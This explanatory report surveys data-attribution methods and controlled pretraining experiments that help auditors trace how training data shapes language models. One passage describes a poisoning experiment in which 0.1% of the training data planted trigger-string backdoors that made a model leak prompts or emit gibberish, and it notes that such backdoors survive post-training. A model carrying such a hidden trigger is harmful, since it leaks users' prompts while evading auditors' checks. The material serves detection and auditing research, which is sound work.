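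MAGIC's replay costs three to five times as much as the original training. If that ratio held for the larger Olmo 3 model, one query would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. An auditor who wants to know how one set of leaked questions affected one score would do better to retrain once without them, which costs a third to a fifth as much and gives the true answer. MAGIC is worthwhile for comparing many possible removals, since a single replay covers every example in the training data.

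The auditor could use the average loss on 500 examination questions as a single query, which needs only one replay but doesn't show which documents helped with which questions. As a compromise, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, replay training for a limited number of weighted combinations of the queries and use the results to estimate the influence on each query separately. Each replay needs an additional forward pass through the training run. Their two versions, MAGE and SPELL, beat other methods with the same budget on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. MAGE is designed to estimate the influence values themselves, and SPELL is designed to predict how retraining would affect each query.

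### How well the estimates predict retraining

The standard test of an estimation method is to remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record the change in its loss on a query. Researchers repeat this many times, removing a different part each time, and compare the true changes with the ones the method predicted. They usually measure the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the changes in the right order and about 0 if its order is random.

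Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas the others had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph. MAGIC became less accurate as the share removed rose towards 20%, for the same reason that the straight line failed when the 9 was a third of the data.

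This comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK and EK-FAC because it tests predictions for a single run with a fixed seed, while both of these older methods are meant to estimate the average over runs. Some of the gap may come from this difference, but their near-zero correlations on Gemma are too low to be useful for either purpose.

EK-FAC does better in tests by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who developed *dattri-LLM*, a software library for running attribution on large models. They continued pretraining three released models on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. They measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes.

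| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.845 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, a sample of entries | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

AdamW-influence, which some of the library's developers helped devise, tracks each example's effect through the later steps of training. It accounts for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and the method needs their values at the moment the model trained on each example, so these have to be recorded during training. On Olmo 3, the sampled version scored all 64 queries in 170 seconds, while EK-FAC took almost an hour and was less accurate.

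The methods that use the whole training run did best, and those that use only the finished model lost much of their accuracy on the larger models. However, each run had only 16 updates and about 65,000 tokens, so leaving out one passage removed a five-hundredth of the data. The experiment also started from pretrained weights, so it can't show whether these methods could trace something Olmo 3 learned from its original trillions of tokens.

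*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method for estimating which training passages influenced a text the model has written. DABGO trains one copy of the model to make the text more likely and another to make it less likely, then measures each training passage's loss under both copies. The passages whose loss differs most between the copies are supposed to be the ones that influenced the text. This assumes that if training on the text changes how well the model predicts a passage, then training on the passage probably shaped the text. Berdoz and colleagues ran a retraining check on models they had trained from scratch.

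To test DABGO, researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. They then removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that DABGO ranked highest for a generated text and trained a new model on the rest. Removing these passages raised the loss on that text more than removing those chosen by TrackStar or two search methods. Retraining is the right kind of test, but this one covered only about four generated texts.

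They relied mainly on a test that needs less compute, giving the finished model one more training step on the top-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the text changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the change with 20 passages was 77% for DABGO, 68% for BM25, 10% for TrackStar and 9% for random passages. BM25 is a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The test may favour DABGO because both take training steps on one text and look for a change in another. The test also adds passages to a finished model, which isn't the same as leaving them out of training.

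### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Retraining is too expensive for most researchers to do often, so many tests instead check whether a method can find facts planted in the training data. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on documents that state invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only from these documents. They then asked the model about each fact in a form that none of the documents used, and had each attribution method rank the documents by influence on the answer. If *N* documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that the method ranks in its top *N*.

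The methods got worse as the facts became more common. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35 throughout. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero when the researchers added distractors, documents that copied the form of the question but described a different function.

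BM25, which matches words, still performed well because the documents that state a fact about a function contain that function's unusual name. Facts in ordinary web text don't always come with such a distinctive name, so this result probably overstates how well word matching would work there. But the gradient-based methods had access to the same names and still failed to find the documents.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two features of the usual calculation. One is the loss. If the model gives a token probability *p*, then

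gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. But a model that has learned a fact well is often very sure of the tokens that state it, so the most informative part of the document hardly counts. The other problem is that methods average over all the tokens in a document, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with the fact.

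The researchers replaced the loss with the negative log-odds and scored each document by only its highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, a simple method that multiplies the two gradients without correcting for curvature had a recall of 0.01. Selecting the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, the new loss alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. Applying both changes to six methods raised each one's average recall by between 35 percentage points, for TrackStar, and 72.

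High recall shows that a method finds documents containing the fact, which isn't quite the same as measuring their influence. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one may change nothing, so a method that correctly estimated the effect of removing single documents would give each a low score. It should still rank them above documents about something else, but the differences could be small enough for noise to hide. Part of the drop in recall may therefore come from scoring documents one at a time. An auditor who cares about leaked questions that appear on many websites should estimate the effect of removing all the copies together, which may differ from the sum of their individual scores.

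Removing many documents at once before retraining gets around this problem. Yu and colleagues tested each method this way on an existing benchmark of factual questions. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight different seeds and measured the average fall in accuracy. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and the new loss and token selection together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Token selection made little difference here once the loss had changed. So the new loss helps find documents that influence the model, and token selection may be useful mainly on texts like those in CATT.

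Some methods look only for the likely sources of an answer, without estimating influence. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) describe FakeWiki, a test with 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. They continued pretraining nine open-weight models on the articles and reworded versions of them, asked the models questions, and tried to find the article behind each answer. The collection also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but lack the facts needed for the answer. A method succeeds if its top ten results include the right article or a reworded version that keeps the facts.

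The best search method for each model and type of question succeeded 37.3% of the time on average. A small neural network trained to match answers to articles, using features such as the model's activations, succeeded 52.2% of the time. It succeeded 77.2% of the time on plain questions, compared with 55.7% for search, but only 17.7% of the time on indirect questions about the same facts, compared with 12.0% for search.

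The comparison covers eleven search methods but leaves out the methods an auditor would most want to see, namely BM25, which did so well in CATT, and all the gradient-based methods. The neural network also learned from examples in which the researchers already knew the right article, and an auditor examining someone else's model would rarely have such examples. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not definitively show that an article caused an answer, and they never retrained a model without an article to see whether its answer changed. Their method is closer in purpose to OLMoTrace, which finds training documents worth reading.

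### What the methods still depend on

All these methods need the training data, or at least a set of documents that includes the ones whose influence is being estimated. With an open-weight model, an outsider can compute gradients for any public text, and gradient matching uses those gradients to choose substitute data for fine-tuning. But if the developer never trained on that text, the scores describe how it might have affected the model. With a closed model, the outsider lacks both the data and the gradients. Influence estimates are therefore mainly available to developers and to people who study fully open models.

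Gradient-based estimates still require a lot of computation. Training consists mostly of computing gradients, so computing one for every document afterwards takes roughly as much computation as another training pass over the data. Liu and colleagues tested their version of EK-FAC on a model with 32 billion weights, the size of the larger Olmo 3, and four top-end processors handled 16.1 passages of 512 tokens a second. At that speed, processing the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 21 years, or about a month with a thousand processors. This is still much less computation than retraining once for every document, and an investigator can store compressed gradients and reuse them for later queries. Scoring only a shortlist from a word search would reduce the computation further, but could miss influential documents that use different words.

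The more accurate methods also require more of the developer's records. MAGIC and AdamW-influence depend on the order of the data and the optimizer's state throughout training. Someone who has the data, its order, the code and the starting weights, but not the optimizer states, would have to rerun the training to regenerate them.

Retraining also remains the standard for judging the estimates, and Berdoz and colleagues describe it as the ground-truth definition of influence. The checks so far used small models, fine-tuning or very short runs of continued pretraining, because researchers can afford to repeat these. None removed documents from the pretraining data of a large modern model and compared the result with a prediction. An auditor who applied EK-FAC to Olmo 3's full pretraining data would get a score for every document but have little idea how far to trust the scores.

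Influence scores can still help decide what to test. If someone building a monitor wants to know which post-training data disturbs a signal, an influence estimate might narrow hundreds of datasets to five, which controlled training runs could then compare. A method with a correlation of 0.4 could be quite useful for this, although it would be poor evidence in a dispute about a particular document.

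### Whether attribution should guide pretraining

Matlin and colleagues argue that the field should judge attribution by whether it helps developers make better decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies to the run that produced it. Developers would gain more from learning which property made the influential documents useful, since they could look for that property in new data without repeating the compute-intensive calculation.

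The past influence of training data is a poor guide to its future value, because that value depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains. Text that taught a model basic arithmetic may have been very influential, but more of it won't help a model that can already add. An advanced proof may not help early in training but help a great deal later.

Matlin and colleagues illustrate the difficulties with a 2025 project by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the text that made a small Pythia model produce toxic language. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising about 2% of tokens during pretraining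 instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to 1 billion weights, with little loss of fluency.

This is encouraging, and it fits CATT's finding that a document's average score can hide the part that matters. But all the models trained on the same text, so it is unclear whether the rule would work on a new corpus. The result also doesn't show that EK-FAC was worth the compute, because a classifier that recognises toxic words might have worked as well with much less.

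Matlin and colleagues propose a comparison to settle this. One group would derive selection rules from attribution, and others would use methods that need less computation, such as classifiers or filters based on how predictable a text is. All would work on data that nobody had used to develop the rules. Each group would have the same total budget, which for the attribution group would have to cover discovering its rules. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if the attribution rules don't outperform the other methods. They report no experiments of their own.

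Existing evidence that attribution improves training falls short of this standard. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on general instructions and tested it on summarising conversations. At each step they compared the batch's gradients with those of an example summary and dropped the less helpful half of the batch. The final perplexity on the test summaries fell from 6.31 to 5.11. But they compared this only with other gradient-based selection and with training on everything, so a search for instructions about summarising, which needs little compute, might have done just as well.

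Comparing methods at equal budgets makes sense for developers, who have to choose how to spend money on the next model. It suits auditors less well, because they want to explain a model that already exists and may be willing to spend a lot on a reliable answer. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a selection rule can also improve training for reasons unrelated to the explanation that suggested it, so a better next model wouldn't prove that the attribution for the last one was correct.

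## Experiments that train models from scratch

Attribution methods are designed to predict the results of retraining. Researchers with the resources to retrain can instead run a controlled pretraining experiment, in which they train models that differ in one deliberately chosen way and compare the results.

When researchers train two models from scratch and change only the data, any difference between the models must come from the data or from chance. They can limit the role of chance by giving both models the same starting weights and data order, or by repeating the experiment with several random seeds. Comparing existing models is a poor substitute. If a Qwen model beats a Llama model of the same size on medical questions, the training data may be the reason, but the two models also differ in architecture, optimizer and length of training.

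Sometimes researchers need to train only one model. They can add a random half of a set of test questions to its training data and hold back the rest. The two halves should be about equally hard, so if the model does much better on the half it trained on, having seen those questions is almost certainly the reason.

### Ten experiments in one run

Training a separate model for each research question is expensive, so Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and used 1.8% of the text for the experiments. The Allen Institute had already trained the same model without these changes, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had a control at little extra cost. They copied its starting weights and data order so that the two models would differ only because of the experiments.

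One experiment recreates the hospital's problem. Bordt and Pawelczyk took questions from seven benchmarks and added some of them, with the correct answers, to the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each. They left out another 10,000. Training on the questions raised the model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point on those added 4 times and 19 points on those added 144 times.

They added another group of questions only early in the run. After roughly 150 billion more tokens, most of the advantage had disappeared, although it was still measurable at 144 repetitions. Oddly, it was also measurable at 4 repetitions but not at 12 or 36. They suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically. If so, the 1-point effect in the main experiment may also come partly from the choice of questions.

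An auditor who finds a few old copies of an examination in the training data therefore has some reason to expect a small effect. But the effect may differ in size in another model. When the researchers repeated the run with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights, contamination affected the larger ones more, and the hospital's model is probably larger than any of these.

Another experiment measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact. The researchers took four texts about invented subjects and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, they asked the model being trained questions about these subjects and measured the probability it gave to the right answers. If the probability was well below a rising target, they doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training, and if it was well above, they halved it. In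 total they inserted 26 million tokens, about 0.003% of the training data for each original text. They say the model acquired the knowledge, but it answered only 25% of the factual questions correctly.

They also replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic arithmetic problems that took up to ten steps to solve. This greatly improved accuracy on new five-step problems, which was 51.5%, compared with 5.8% for the control. It had little effect on 11-step problems, which were longer than any in the added data. Accuracy on those was 7.2%, compared with 4.6% for the control and 4.3% for guessing.

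In the poisoning experiment, the researchers trained the model to repeat a user's message whenever it contained a certain string of unusual characters. The poisoned examples made up 0.1% of the training data. The finished model leaked many more prompts when the string was present and behaved much like the control when it was absent. A second trigger, taught with 0.01% of the data, made the model write gibberish. An auditor with the training data could search it for odd repeated characters, while one who could only query the model would have to guess the strings. The researchers did not post-train their model, but the earlier work they were replicating found that such backdoors often survive post-training.

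The watermark experiment tested a way to prove that a model trained on particular data. The researchers added random noise *w* to the numbers that represent some of the training tokens and kept a record of it. They later calculated

*x* = (∇ℓ · *w*) / (σ‖∇ℓ‖)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean version of those numbers, and σ is the size of the noise. If the model never trained with this noise, *x* should average zero. For noise it did train with, *x* averaged above zero, more so when the noise came late in training. For text seen only once, this test worked better than adding a rare token as a canary, while an ordinary loss-based membership test detected nothing. However, only the developer can add the noise, because it goes into the model's inputs during training and not into the text. An examination board could not plant this watermark on its website.

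The run also provided evidence that the model forgets text it trained on. Its loss on a batch of text was lowest about 25 steps after it trained on that batch, then rose towards the loss of the control, which had never trained on the batch. Tests of whether a developer used the data it declared rely on this temporary drop in loss, so they should work best on checkpoints saved soon after the model trained on the text being tested.

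### Whether the experiments interfere

Running ten experiments together is only useful if they don't affect one another. Let *Y*ᵢ(*S*) be the outcome of experiment *i* in a run that includes the set of experiments *S*. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if *Y*ᵢ has the same distribution whether experiment *i* runs alone or with any combination of the others. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of training run, so they used short runs of continued pretraining:

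1. They took a checkpoint of the Allen Institute's model and measured the outcome of every experiment.
2. They trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the text replaced by data from one experiment.
3. They measured every outcome again, to see whether the data for one experiment changed the result of another.
4. They repeated this for each experiment, then once with the data from all of them together.

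Each short run had a thousandth as many steps as the main one. To judge whether a change was larger than expected by chance, the researchers compared it with how much the scores drifted over 2,000 steps of ordinary training.

The method detected interference between benchmarks: training on the answers to one set of science questions, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. The researchers found no such effects among the experiments in their own run, or when they repeated the test on models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The test could still miss effects that build up over a whole run. It also could not cover one experiment, which removed certain passages from the training data, because the checkpoint had already been trained on those passages.

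Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work, and all five led to the same general conclusions, although the researchers were not trying to reproduce exact numbers. Two others have no reported results. The experiments had little effect on the model's overall performance, which was 55.15% on held-out benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for the control.

Running several experiments in the same training run suits small additions to the data that have specific effects, because changing a large share of the data could alter the whole model and therefore the results of every other experiment.

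### Removing a whole subject

Some changes to training data are so large that testing them requires training new models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data can make an open-weight model safer. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A looser version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

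The filtered models did no better than guessing on one test of the unwanted knowledge, in which they could not compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that the team added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

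A model that has learned something but suppresses it may answer as badly as one that never learned it, so queries alone may not distinguish the two. An auditor with the weights can look for the difference by fine-tuning the model, without knowing anything about its training data. But somebody had to train an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data to establish that filtering caused the lack of knowledge.

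Researchers who remove data also have to decide what replaces it. O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same by training the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, so they measured the effect of replacing biology text with a little more of everything else. The replacement hardly matters when a filter removes 8% of the documents, but it would matter if the filter removed half.

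One of their results shows why such experiments are worth running even when the answer seems obvious. They expected that training on documents full of false information about the subject would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge of it. Instead, the documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to exploit flaws in the test. They had already removed many questions that models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test.

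The filter did not stop the models from using information in the prompt, so it would give little protection in a product with web search. Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other researchers found that models pretrained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. This is a reasonable guess, but it comes from comparing projects that used different models and data.

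When this experiment was published, several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An auditor who knew only that a company had filtered its data could not assume that the company's model was like the ones in this experiment.

### Experiments for choosing the data

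Developers mostly run these experiments to decide what to train on next. Qin and colleagues report running more than 200 ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient) while developing a model with 3 billion weights. They conclude that models improve when developers rewrite and enrich text in addition to filtering it. They also find that data on different subjects stops improving the model at different points in training, and that adding more of one kind of data can badly damage other abilities unless the mixture stays balanced.

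Qin and colleagues therefore trained their model on web text, code and science for the first 6 trillion tokens, with no separate question-and-answer data. Such data then made up 30% of the next trillion tokens and 70% of the last trillion. The finished model's overall score was comparable to an Olmo 3 model's with more than twice as many weights. But question-and-answer text closely resembles a benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Qin and colleagues warn that the choice of evaluation method affects how much progress a model appears to make.

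Developers who publish their ablations let outsiders see why they chose their data mixture. But developers mostly look at capabilities when choosing a mixture, so an auditor worried about dishonesty or bias would need experiments that measured those.

### What a run costs

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to calculate the gradients. A run with *N* weights and *D* tokens therefore takes roughly 6*ND* operations. For the ten-experiment run, that is 6 × 1.5 billion × 210 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²¹. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, it cost a little under $6,000.

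| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of the ten-experiment run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Train Once, Answer All*, main model | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, one model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 12 |
| Qin and colleagues, final model | 3 billion | 8 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 76 |
| Olmo 3, larger model, pretraining | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 560 |
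| xAI's Grok 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 260,000 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated the figure for Grok 4 in September 2025. The largest models since then have probably used more.

A university group can afford the ten-experiment run, and a well-funded institute can afford several runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. No auditor could repeat the training of Grok 4 even once, let alone once for each question. Outsiders therefore have to experiment on much smaller models to learn about the largest ones.

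### What a different seed changes

Models of the same size trained on the same data still differ slightly. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) presents 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. It also provides a statistical method for judging whether a finding would hold across such versions or is specific to one of them.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They added nine new training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

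κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a test with four options, each chosen equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means the models agree on 62.5% of the questions. An auditor could therefore use a retrained model to estimate the original's average score, but not to find out which patients' questions the original would get wrong.

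Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training and unusual accuracy afterwards. Someone who had trained only one model of that size might have drawn conclusions from an outlier. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias, so using one such score to compare two training datasets could mislead.

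Some of their evidence is more encouraging for tool builders. They trained simple classifiers to detect grammar, names, sentiment and topic from the models' internal activations, and the results were similar across seeds. However, they trained a new classifier for each model, so a monitor built on one training run might still fail on another if the second model represents the same information differently.

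All these models are small. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion weights that other researchers trained with different seeds, but those researchers had not released the checkpoints.

### Whether small runs pick the better dataset

Developers routinely choose training data by comparing small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion weights) and three seeds, though they stopped many of the repeat runs early. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-weight model, based on average scores across ten tests.

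Training models with 150 million weights on each corpus and comparing their results identified the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of the roughly 60 wrong choices were probably between corpora that performed almost equally well, so choosing the worse one would make little difference. The more elaborate method of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating was no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

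How well small models predicted the better corpus depended heavily on the test. Tiny models could show which corpus would do better on ARC-Easy, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly anything short of the full-size run was informative. On programming tests, the small models almost never produced a correct answer, so their accuracy was useless for comparing corpora. When the researchers instead measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers, the researchers could pick the better corpus about 80% of the time. This measure did not help predict accuracy on mathematics tests.

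Chance is a problem here too. When models with 1 billion weights were trained with different seeds, their scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some corpora. With that much variation, the difference in score between two models, each trained on a different corpus, has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Training *n* models on each corpus and averaging the scores divides this by √*n*. Researchers would need about 32 models per corpus for a true difference of 1 point to be twice its standard error. The contamination experiment largely avoids the need for so many models because it can compare questions within the same model.

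Magnusson and colleagues tested only modest jumps in scale. Training a model with 150 million weights takes about 2% of the computation needed for one with 1 billion, whereas Grok 4 probably took roughly 700,000 times as much computation as their largest run. They also trained every model on 100 tokens per weight, while Qin and colleagues used about 2,700. When the K2 Team extrapolated to 31 billion weights, the order of its data mixes reversed, which shows that a ranking from small models can mislead.

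An effect can grow or shrink as models get larger. Contamination had more effect on larger models, but in the short interference tests, the arithmetic problems raised accuracy by 45.4 points in the small Olmo 2 model, 18.2 points in the model with 7 billion weights and 7.6 points in the one with 13 billion, because the larger models could already solve most of the problems. In the full runs, the model with 179 million weights was too small to learn from these problems, so someone who had trained only that model might have concluded that the data was useless.

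An experiment on a small model is therefore better evidence that an effect can occur than of how large the effect will be in other models. The five replications suggest that some general findings carry over between models and training recipes. None of these experiments tested whether those findings carry over to a large commercial model with secret data and extensive post-training.

### Starting from a released checkpoint

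Continued pretraining avoids part of this problem because researchers can experiment on the model they care about, or an earlier version of it. They train one copy of a checkpoint on ordinary text and another on the same text with a small change. In the interference tests, replacing 0.1% of the text for 100 steps raised accuracy on the easiest arithmetic problems by 20 points, while replacing 0.001% generally had no measurable effect. Replacing 5% slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, so replacing more text can change more than the experimenter intended.

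| Design | Training needed | Suitable question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full runs | A full run for each change, plus a control | What if the model had never trained on this subject? | Too expensive to repeat for large models |
| Many experiments in one run | One full run, plus a control | What do small additions to the data do? | Experiments may interfere |
| Continued pretraining | A short run for each change, plus a control | What would more of this data do to this checkpoint? | Cannot undo earlier training |

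The Olmo team's GSM8K comparison may be unreliable because both models could already have trained on the leaked questions. Models also forget much of what they learn early in training, so adding test questions to a finished model could exaggerate the effect of questions that the developer included a trillion tokens before training ended.

Researchers still need to train a model from scratch to learn what it would be like if some data had been absent from the start. This is how they find out, for example, whether filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject, or whether a model could complete a passage it had never trained on. They also need to train from scratch to study abilities that form early in training, unless the developer has released a checkpoint from before those abilities form.

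### Who has to do the training

Auditors can often use experiments that other people have run. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 processor-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour, and released their models and data so that others would not have to repeat the work. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, which auditors can use to check whether a test distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

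A model's developer is in the best position to run experiments that answer questions about that particular model. It has the data, the code and the checkpoints, and it can build experiments into the training run. According to Bordt and Pawelczyk, the developers of Apertus did this, but few other open training runs include experiments. One of the ten experiments in Bordt and Pawelczyk's own run came from another research group that did not know the details of the other nine, so outsiders can in principle contribute experiments.

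An examination board could use this to help the hospital. It would give the developer 1,000 unpublished questions, have it add a random half of them to the training data four times each, and compare the finished model's accuracy on the two halves. This would measure the effect of leaked questions in the model the hospital might buy. If the model's accuracy is around 70%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the board could detect an effect of 19 points but not one of 1 point. Detecting a 1-point effect would take more than 30,000 questions. The board would also have to arrange the experiment before training began and trust the developer to add the questions as agreed.
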